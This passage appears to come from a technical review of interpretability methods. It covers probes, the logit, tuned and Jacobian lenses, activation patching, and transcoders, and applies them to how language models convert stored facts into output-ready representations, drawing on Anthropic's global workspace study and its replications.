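Whether a probe transfers from one layer to another doesn't show whether a conversion took place. In the two-axis example, a layer copies the colour from axis 1 to axis 2, but a probe on axis 1 stays accurate after the copy, so successful transfer doesn't rule out a conversion.

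Transfer can also fail without any conversion. Suppose a layer adds 3 to axis 1 for every input, so that red goes from +1 to +4 and blue from −1 to +2. A probe that checks the sign of axis 1 now labels everything red and is right only half the time. The colours are still on axis 1, as far apart as before.

Hidden states in real models drift with depth. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each layer of Pythia 12B to predict the model's final output, then tested each probe on the other layers. Probes usually predicted almost as well on nearby layers. Their predictions worsened more between layers whose hidden states differed more as a whole, as measured by covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the hidden state vary together (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the loss in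 prediction quality and the similarity of the matrices).

They also found that two entries with very large variance appeared early in the network. Probes trained on layers with these entries and tested on layers without them did worse than probes trained and tested the other way round. Neither pattern relates to any particular piece of information.

Testing probes for several properties between the same two layers can help distinguish a conversion from general drift. If the probe for colour fails but those for size and position keep working, general drift is a less likely explanation. That would still not show that the model needed the new format.

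### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate hidden state. Let *h_k* be the hidden state after layer *k*, *W_U* the unembedding, and Norm the rescaling that the model applies before it. The model's final logits are

*W_U* Norm(*h_k* + everything the remaining layers add),

and the logit lens leaves out the remaining layers:

LogitLens(*h_k*) = *W_U* Norm(*h_k*).

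In the two-axis example, the logit lens detects the copy that a probe on axis 1 misses, because the lens measures only the directions that the unembedding uses.

For the same reason, the lens can miss information that other components can read. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that something the model relies on later may never appear among the top tokens, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The lens also gives strange results on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older open models, the lens's top-ranked token was often the one the model had just read.

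*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this weakness of the logit lens to drift, which can leave intermediate states misaligned with the unembedding. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for it by adding a trained translator for each layer, made up of a matrix *A_k* and an offset *b_k*:

TunedLens(*h_k*) = LogitLens(*A_k h_k* + *b_k*).

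Training adjusts the translator until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. This gives much better predictions than the logit lens, but the translator may perform some of the computation that the model's later layers have yet to do.

Suppose the tuned lens's translator adds the value on axis 1 to axis 2 and leaves axis 1 unchanged. It turns the early state (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the lens gives "red" a probability of 0.98 before the model has copied anything. The colour looks output-ready because the translator performed the conversion. The translator also applies the same matrix to every prompt, so if the model makes the copy for most prompts but not for a few, the lens will still predict "red" for those few, although the model never reaches that answer.

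Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk in two ways. They trained the translators on the model's own outputs instead of the correct answers, so training didn't reward the translators for finding answers that the model itself didn't give. They also searched for the directions that most affected the lens, erased each one from the hidden states, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens therefore mostly used directions that also affected the model's output, but this doesn't show whether the model had already converted the information in them.

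Comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens is more informative than using either alone. If the tuned lens finds the answer at layer 10 and the logit lens finds it only at layer 25, the answer was linearly recoverable well before the unembedding could decode it. A conversion would produce this gap, but drift could too.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the output depends on a particular part of the model's internal state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts that differ in one fact, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The procedure has five steps:

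1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt, called the source, and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, called the destination, and record the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the destination prompt again, but overwrite one part of the internal state with the saved value from the source.
4. Measure how far the logits have moved toward "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

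The usual measure is the logit difference *D*, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect compares the change in *D* with the full gap between the two unpatched runs:

*E* = (*D* patched − *D* destination) / (*D* source − *D* destination).

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it moved the logit difference to its value in the source run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of the answer because using the probability can miss components that push against the correct answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar ratio and explains that it can fall below 0 when the patch favours the other answer, and can exceed 1 because the reference is not an upper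 limit.

In the two-axis example, let the destination be a red object and the source a blue one, so that the red-minus-blue logit difference is +4 in the destination run and −4 in the source run. Swapping the axes then has these normalised effects:

| Part copied from the blue run | Difference if copied before the conversion | *E* | Difference if copied after the conversion | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
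| Axis 1 | −4 | 1 | +4 | 0 |
| Axis 2 | +4 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Both axes | −4 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The reversal between the two axes is the sign of a conversion. Patching both axes, which amounts to patching the whole hidden state, gives the same result before and after the conversion, so it can locate the layers and positions where the information matters but can't show that the format has changed.

The result also depends on the choice of prompts. A patch transfers every difference between the two runs, so the prompts should differ only in the property under study. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment on how models explain their answers where the prompts could not be matched this way. Changing which option a hint named also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the experiment could not separate the two effects.

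It also matters which run supplies the values. Copying values from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether that part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" only if it has both words. Corrupting either word breaks the answer, but if both are corrupted, restoring only one does not bring it back.

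Finally, a late layer may have a strong effect only because it passes on what an earlier layer computed, so a strong effect at a layer doesn't show that the information came from there. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the source of information in the model's weights from the places where it starts to affect behaviour, which activation patching finds.

### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed part, while path patching restricts the change to one receiving component. Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A also affects the output directly, and B only strengthens or weakens the signal.

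This distinction matters for reformatting. In the two-axis example, if only the copying layer receives the swapped value of axis 1 and everything else receives the original, the logit difference still changes from +4 to −4. If everything except the copying layer receives the swapped value, the difference stays at +4. The colour on axis 1 therefore affects the answer only through the copy.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models writing rhyming couplets, and their probes and patches often disagreed. For path patching, they first ran a prompt with only the hidden state at the rhyme word replaced, and saved what certain attention heads output at the following line break. They then ran the original prompt and inserted only those saved outputs. Any resulting change in the rhyme must have come from the rhyme word and passed through those heads.

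### Patching a subspace

The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a real model rarely stores a property in a single entry as the two-axis example does. Researchers therefore patch along a chosen direction or set of directions. For a direction *u* of length 1, the patched state is

*h* patched = *h* destination + *u* (*u* · (*h* source − *h* destination)).

Patching along a direction *u* replaces the part of the hidden state that lies along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers can use a probe's weights as *u* or search for the direction whose patch most changes the output.

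Makelov and colleagues object in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model was not using. A small change to the two-axis example shows how. Suppose that no layer copies the colour to axis 2. The unembedding reads only axis 2, so nothing reads axis 1. A red object gives (1, 0), a blue one gives (−1, 0), and the logit difference is 0 for both.

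Suppose we patch from blue to red along the diagonal direction *u* = (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by (−2, 0), so the patch adds (−1, −1) and the red state becomes (0, −1). The logit difference drops to −4. Axis 1 has no effect on the output and axis 2 does not normally vary with colour, so this drop does not show that the diagonal direction normally carries colour to the output. The patch used the colour difference on axis 1 to move axis 2, a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

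A search for the direction with the largest effect could easily return this diagonal. Patching the whole hidden state would reveal the problem, because it gives (−1, 0) and leaves the logit difference at 0. Makelov and colleagues likewise compare patches along single directions with patches of full components. Their task uses sentences in which one person gives something to another. The model should name the recipient, and the patches are meant to make it name the giver.

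Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about how often the problem occurs and what should count as one, but it is arithmetically possible. A subspace patch should therefore come with a patch of the full state and a test of whether the direction combines a part that nothing reads with a part that normally does not vary.

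### Effects that patching hides or creates

A component can matter even though removing it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that take over when another head fails. Earlier work found that such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a head that normally adds 10 to a logit may lower the logit by only 3. If a component that converts information into another format has a backup, removing it would therefore make the conversion look less important than it is.

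Recent studies suggest that testing one component at a time can be especially misleading in large models. Gong had models judge whether the current letter matched the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Disabling the ten most important attention heads lowered sensitivity, a measure of how well the model separates matches from non-matches, by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B. Gong concludes that larger models spread the task over more heads. In Ma and Rui's rhyme study, patching heads one at a time had no measurable effect, but patching five together had a large one. Finding no effect from a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head plays no part.

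Patching can also put the model in a state it would never produce by itself, and researchers may learn little about its ordinary behaviour from how it responds. *reward-lens* (2026) warns that this risk is greatest when researchers replace values with zeros. Random noise can cause similar problems. Zhang and Nanda found that certain feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL looked two to five times as important for recalling facts when prompts were corrupted with noise as when one name was swapped for another. Noise also made a head that normally helps with the recipient task appear to harm it. They therefore recommend swapping words to make another natural prompt.

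Even with natural prompts, patching only part of a hidden state can still create a state the model never produces. In the two-axis example, swapping axis 1 after the copy produces (−1, 1), with one axis encoding blue and the other red, whereas the model's own two copies always agree. No later step uses axis 1, so the conflict is harmless here, but a later layer in a real model might respond to it. Separating an old copy from a new one always requires making them disagree. Researchers can check the result by making patches of the same size in random directions and by repeating the test with several sets of prompts.

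### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Probes and subspace patches require researchers to decide in advance which property to look for. Sparse dictionary methods instead break activity into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder takes the layer's input *h* and computes

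*z* = *f*(*W_enc h* + *b_enc*), then predicted output = *W_dec z* + *b_dec*.

Each entry of *z* is one feature's activation, and *f* is a nonlinear function. Training keeps most entries at zero. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it directly raises or lowers. This may help distinguish the two formats. A feature that responds to red objects without directly raising the logits of colour words might belong to the stored format, and one that directly raises the logit of "red" might belong to the output-ready format.

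An attribution graph connects the input tokens, active features and output logits, with each link showing how much one directly increases another. A link from a feature that stores a colour to a feature that promotes the output "red" would suggest where the conversion takes place. Hanna and Ameisen's method calculates these direct effects exactly, but only with the attention weights and normalisation held fixed. The graph can therefore show what an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

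The transcoder also imitates its layer imperfectly. The difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, called the reconstruction error, has no labelled features. If a feed-forward layer writes (0, 1) and the transcoder predicts (0, 0.8), the error is (0, 0.2). A conversion that happens mostly in this error would be missing from the graph. Hanna and Ameisen therefore test their labels in the original model by setting features to zero or multiplying their activations by five. They run the same tests on random features, because zeroing random features occasionally harms performance too.

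### What would demonstrate reformatting

The methods give different evidence for the three claims that information is present, is in a usable format, and is used:

| Method | Present | Usable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with controls | Yes | Suggests it, if some later component reads those directions | No |
| Probe tested on another layer | Yes | Shows shared directions, but drift can hide them | No |
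| Erasure | Checked first with a probe | Not tested separately | Yes, for what linear classifiers can find |
| Logit lens | Yes, when the answer appears | By the unembedding, if later layers leave it alone | No |
| Tuned lens | Yes | Unclear, because the translator may do the conversion | No |
| Patching a whole hidden state | Yes, if the output changes | By some later component, in an unknown format | Yes |
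| Patching a subspace | Yes, if no dormant pathway is involved | Along the patched directions | Yes |
| Path patching | Yes, if the output changes | By the chosen component | Yes |
| Attribution graph | Suggests it through feature labels | Suggests which features read it | Only after tests in the original model |

No single row is enough to demonstrate reformatting, because the claim covers two formats and the step between them. A convincing demonstration would need four results about the same piece of information:

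- Probes with suitable controls find the information before and after the proposed step, and the later layers hold it along directions that did not carry it before.
- Patching the old directions changes the output before the step but has much less effect after it, while patching the new directions has little effect before the step and a large one after it.
- Changing the old directions before the step also changes the information along the new ones, and this stops when researchers hold the output of the proposed step fixed.
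- Holding that output fixed also removes most of the effect on the model's answer, and inserting only the converted version brings the effect back.

Random directions and unrelated properties should not show the same pattern. If the answer still changes when researchers hold the step's output fixed, the information is also reaching the model's output by another route, perhaps through a backup component. Researchers would have to trace that route before concluding that the step performs the conversion.

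## How does a stored fact become the next word?

Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model that has stored this fact continues with "basketball". The word is not in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from its weights and get it to the last position, "of", in a form that the unembedding scores highly. Work from 2022 and 2023 described where in the network this happens, and later studies kept the outline but revised several details.

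### Tracing one fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter for recalling a fact, using a kind of activation patching they called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its hidden states. They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". Finally, they reran the noisy prompt many times, restoring one saved hidden state each time, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

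Across about a thousand facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, could recover 8.7 points, even though this token comes well before the position where the model answers. Restoring the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store the fact and retrieve it as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

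That conclusion now looks too strong. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with swapped names suggests that noise exaggerates the role of these feed-forward layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) also found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers causal tracing identifies are not reliably the best ones to edit when changing a fact.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the fact from the subject to the answer. They cut the attention links between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, a few layers at a time. From the effects on the answer, they described three steps:

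1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. The relation, here "plays the sport of", reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position extract the matching attribute from the subject.

Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability when done in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does. To check the enrichment step, the researchers applied the unembedding to the hidden state at the subject's last token and counted how many of the 50 top-scoring words were related to the subject. The share grew with depth and fell when they disabled early feed-forward layers.

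In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) describes the same process for Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", the model combines information about the current token with the information that the previous one was "Michael", and feed-forward layers use the combination to retrieve facts about him. They retrieve both "Chicago" and "basketball" because the model has no information at that position about which fact will be needed.

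Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the third step involves several mechanisms rather than a single lookup. Each pushes toward the answer but is often too weak to produce it alone. Some heads respond to the subject and raise the logits of many of its attributes. Others respond to the relation and raise the logits of many possible answers, whoever the subject is. Suppose the first kind adds 2 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago", and the second adds 2 to those of "basketball" and "football". "Basketball" then has 4 and the other two have 2 each, which gives it a probability of 0.79 among the three, even though neither kind of head raised it more than a wrong answer.

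### Selecting a fact and rewriting it

An attention head that extracts a fact might just select it, or might also reformat it. Suppose the hidden state at "Jordan" holds the sport on axis 1 and the city on axis 2, and the unembedding reads only axis 3. To supply the sport, a head must select what is on axis 1 and reformat it by writing it on axis 3. If the sport were already on axis 3 at "Jordan", the head would only need to select it and could copy it unchanged.

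Geva and colleagues' word counts suggest that some stored information is already in an output-ready form at the subject's own position, since applying the unembedding there revealed the subject's attributes. Nanda suggests this is because many later computations need a concept such as "basketball", so it helps to have one consistent direction for it, and in some contexts the model must output the word next. A direction that serves all these uses would end up partly aligned with the unembedding's row for the word.

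Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found evidence that copying is not the whole of it. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, they took the subject's hidden state *s* at a middle layer and the final hidden state *o* at the position where the model answers. For each relation *r*, they approximated everything in between by one linear map:

*o* ≈ *β W_r s* + *b_r*.

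The matrix *W_r* is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives, averaged over a few example subjects. Each derivative measures how much an entry of *o* changes when an entry of *s* changes slightly. The constant *β* scales the matrix up because the raw derivatives underestimated the change in *o*. For example, the map for "plays the instrument" turns the hidden state for Miles Davis into one that the unembedding decodes as "trumpet".

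In GPT-J, the linear map chose the same word as the model for more than 60% of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. Applying the unembedding directly to *s* worked less well, and so did adding a fixed vector to *s*. So for these relations, the model stores the fact at the subject in a different form from the one it uses to give the answer, and the two forms differ roughly by a change of directions. For other relations, such as a company's chief executive, the linear map almost never gave the model's answer. Those answers must depend on the subject in a more complicated way.

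The maps also stopped working when Hernandez and colleagues took *s* from late layers. They suggested that, at the subject's position, the model first gathers facts about the subject and then switches to predicting the token that follows. Recall therefore seems to involve both selection and a change of format. But *W_r* approximates the combined effect of many heads and feed-forward layers, so it cannot show which of them changes the format.

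### Stages across the layers

Neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model must read and write in largely the same format. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several families of open models, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy. The first and last layers were the main exceptions. If each layer read a format that only the layer before it writes, deleting a layer would have broken the model.

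From these results and others, they proposed four overlapping stages:

| Stage | What the layers mainly do |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about what the text means |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into support for possible next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely candidates and settle the final probabilities |

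The step from the second stage to the third resembles a conversion into an output-ready form. Averages over many prompts suggest this step, but they don't show whether any given fact passes through every stage in order. The stages fit the recall account. Combining "Michael" and "Jordan" belongs to the first stage, looking up facts about him to the second, and making "basketball" more likely to the third.

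### One concept, several languages

Multilingual models let researchers separate a concept from the word that expresses it. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models prompts whose answer was one non-English word, such as the Chinese translation of French "fleur". They applied the logit lens at every layer. The English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word in the middle layers, but the Chinese word overtook it in the last layers.

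Wendler and colleagues explained this by proposing a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages. The model may not be answering in English and then translating. The logit lens can only show internal states as words, so a concept with no language of its own would still appear as the word whose direction it most resembles.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it will answer in. They patched hidden states between translation prompts that differed in both concept and output language. At some layers, this changed the concept while the model went on answering in the same language. They also replaced a hidden state with the average of the states for the same concept across prompts in several languages. The model still translated correctly, and its performance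 even improved. If each language had its own format for the concept, averaging should have made the translations worse.

Whether the shared concepts lean toward English probably depends on training. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, found both Japanese and English words in the middle layers of models with substantial Japanese training. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued for a stronger role for English, partly because steering models with vectors built from English text worked better even for output in other languages. Both papers have evidence that late layers supply the output language, but they disagree about how neutral between languages the earlier form is.

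### The Jacobian lens

The largest recent study of what middle layers hold is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They looked for concepts a model could talk about, whether or not it was about to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, applies the averaged derivatives that Hernandez and colleagues used for single relations to the output as a whole.

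For each layer *k*, they measured how a small change to the hidden state at position *t* would change the final hidden state at that position and at every later one. They averaged the result over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

*J_k* = average of ∂*h_final*(*t′*) / ∂*h_k*(*t*), for all *t′* ≥ *t*.

The lens then applies this matrix before the model's own unembedding:

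JLens(*h_k*) = softmax(*W_U* Norm(*J_k h_k*)).

Setting *J_k* to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the two-axis example, the J-lens, like the tuned lens, finds the colour before the model has copied it, but its score depends on how often the model makes the copy. If the model copies the colour in only half of all contexts, *J* turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), and the lens gives "red" a probability of 0.88 whether or not the model makes the copy on this prompt.

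Later layers therefore tend, on average, to carry words near the top of the J-lens's list to the output. The information is in a format those layers can convert, but it may not be in the output format yet.

The J-lens and the tuned lens can still give different results. On a prompt whose unstated reasoning steps led through "Mars" to the answer "red", the tuned lens already ranked "red" first at 38% of the model's depth. The J-lens ranked "color" first, then "Mars", and only then "red". Nanda's explanation is that the tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow from a hidden state, including conclusions the model has not yet reached, whereas the J-lens uses a derivative, which measures only the effect of an addition too small to set off further reasoning.

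The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of these vectors can usually reproduce any hidden state exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at once, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of hidden states they can build this way the J-space, and the closest such approximation to a given hidden state is its J-space part. In the layers they measured, this part explained at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

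### Before, inside and after the workspace

The J-lens gave meaningful words only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these layers the workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which the brain shares a few items among many specialised systems. They call the earlier layers "sensory" and the few later layers "motor".

Several measurements change at about the same layers. In the sensory layers, the lens almost never predicts the next token, and its scores look close to random. In the workspace, the lens's top-ranked word tends to stay the same from one token position to the next, as it would if the model were representing an ongoing topic. In the motor layers, this persistence drops, and the lens becomes much more accurate at predicting the next token.

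In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the token the model was about to write, in the final layers.

In that switch, "edly" replaced "orange", but "orange" did not turn into "edly", since the two came from different parts of the task. The switch only resembles the move from memory to action in the brain recordings. A closer case is the request to think of a sport and then name it, where the lens's top word, "Soccer", was also the word the model produced. Across 14 such categories, the lens's ranking of candidates grew closer to the output's ranking toward the end of the workspace.

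All of these statistics come from the lens, so the early layers may seem to hold little only because the lens fails to detect what is there. To check, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions, put the blend into ordinary sentences, and measured where the whole hidden state lay between the two pure cases. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of depth, it stayed near one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This shows that something changes at that depth, but the earlier layers could still hold information the model could put into words. The researchers also concede that they set the upper boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition that separates workspace from motor representations.

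### Exchanging one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers swapped them. For a pair of tokens, they measured how much of each token's J-lens vector the hidden state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to work out "spider" without saying it. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8.

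They repeated this on 50 prompts with one unspoken step. After the swap, the answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier at the median than swapping the two answers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number. If the vector for "spider" had worked only because it already contained some of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

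The next test bears most directly on reformatting. Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each unspoken concept without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation into its J-space part, which carried about 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder, and swapped each separately on 90 prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
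|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

In the last two rows, changing the concept outside the J-space sometimes changed the answer, but seldom when the researchers stopped that change from reaching the J-space. Later layers appear to convert the concept into a J-space form and then use that form to produce the answer. This meets much of the standard set out earlier for demonstrating reformatting, since holding the converted version fixed removes most of the effect of the original.

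This work does not show the conversion step itself. The researchers held the J-space fixed at every layer and position, and they say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter it. The line between the two forms also depends partly on how many vectors the sparse approximation may use, because the remainder is whatever that approximation leaves behind.

The evidence is better for what happens once a concept is in the J-space. The next feed-forward layer responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-space directions as to random ones. A small set of attention heads also copies J-space directions between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of workspace heads that did this most, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads. The model's next token changed at only 5% of positions.

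The model can also use one stored concept to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. The expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 such trials, which also covered months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were weak in the lens before the swap. Either the model handles those concepts elsewhere, or a single word's vector represents them poorly.

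The swaps are also relevant to the dispute over English. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", "big" and "bigger" appeared in English in its middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The English directions therefore carry a concept that later layers turn into Chinese. Nanda is cautious about calling the concept English. The vectors for "big" and 大 may point in mostly the same direction, and if the unembedding rows for English tokens are slightly longer, English tokens will fill the top of any list of logits.

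### Output that does not pass through the workspace

A model can hold information in the J-space without using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a probe would have found no difference between the tasks.

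A second experiment further distinguished the routes. When the model had to continue text with regular line breaks, its character counts did not appear in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked for a line's length, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count guides the model's output in both cases, but it enters the J-space only when the task requires the model to report it or compute with it.

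They then removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. Accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero when the band was wide. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing dropped below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on sentiment classification, grammar judgements, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

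The method did not remove any token among the ten most likely next words. That was sensible for a test of unspoken reasoning, but it left in place the words the model was about to say. The result shows that the model can write fluently without most of the workspace's other contents, but not that it can do so without an output-ready form.

The evidence is mixed on whether recalling simple facts involves the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says it does not, and the full paper calls one-step recall automatic. Yet removing the J-space badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model must answer without options or a source text. The tasks on which performance held up supply the answer somewhere in the prompt. Swapping "France" in the J-space also changed the model's answer to "the capital of France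 is", which asks for a single fact. Perhaps the model can identify a correct fact without the workspace but needs it more often to produce one. Nobody has yet run the Michael Jordan prompt through both kinds of experiment, so it remains unclear whether the enriched subject state of the older account lies inside the J-space, outside it or in both.

### Reproductions and objections

Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the paper, including one by Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens computed from 25 passages. The tests with multilingual prompts and misspelt words worked. Swapping concepts had only a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of, and the bands of layers were less distinct than in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed,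 which Nanda thinks may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the unspoken concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answers themselves always worked at least as well. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. A model could then add a general "Frenchness" to the request for a capital and arrive at Paris without first identifying the country. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the concept matters earlier than the answer counts against this explanation for Claude. The explanation remains possible for Qwen, so the evidence that models retrieve a fact in two separate steps comes mainly from one company's models. Nanda still finds the case for some kind of working memory in the middle layers convincing.

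A smaller check produced the expected order. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, and then showed "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The check used one prompt and no intervention, so it shows where the words appear but not whether they affected Gemma's output.

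*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reaches the opposite conclusion. Its author, a self-described beginner, compared the lenses on two small models with 124 and 355 million parameters. The logit lens was better at predicting the next token at every layer of the smaller model and all but one layer of the larger. This is little evidence against the J-lens, because Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst of the three lenses at this task, and they were looking for words the model does not output next. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more of a problem for a method built on future outputs. But the author did not test whether the J-lens could find an unspoken intermediate concept, and GPT-2 may be too small to hold many.

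*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) narrows what "poised to say" can mean through mathematical analysis. It treats the J-lens as a linear approximation of how a hidden state affects expected future outputs, and finds that these expectations are mostly about the near future and involve few concepts. Nanda notes, however, that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from the effect on later tokens. For example, on the "Jordan" token, "basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible one a little later.

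The lens also has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which a reader has to recognize as one concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. A harder problem is that a list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate. If a model reads that a dog chased a cat, "dog", "cat" and "chase" could all be in the J-space with nothing there to indicate which animal chased the other.

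*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested this by intervening on the J-space of three models. It found no evidence that the models use the J-space to assign concepts to their roles, but interventions along the same directions could change two of the models' answers about those roles. A direction that changes a model's answer about who chased whom may therefore not be the one the model used to work it out.

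## In which tasks has the conversion been traced step by step?

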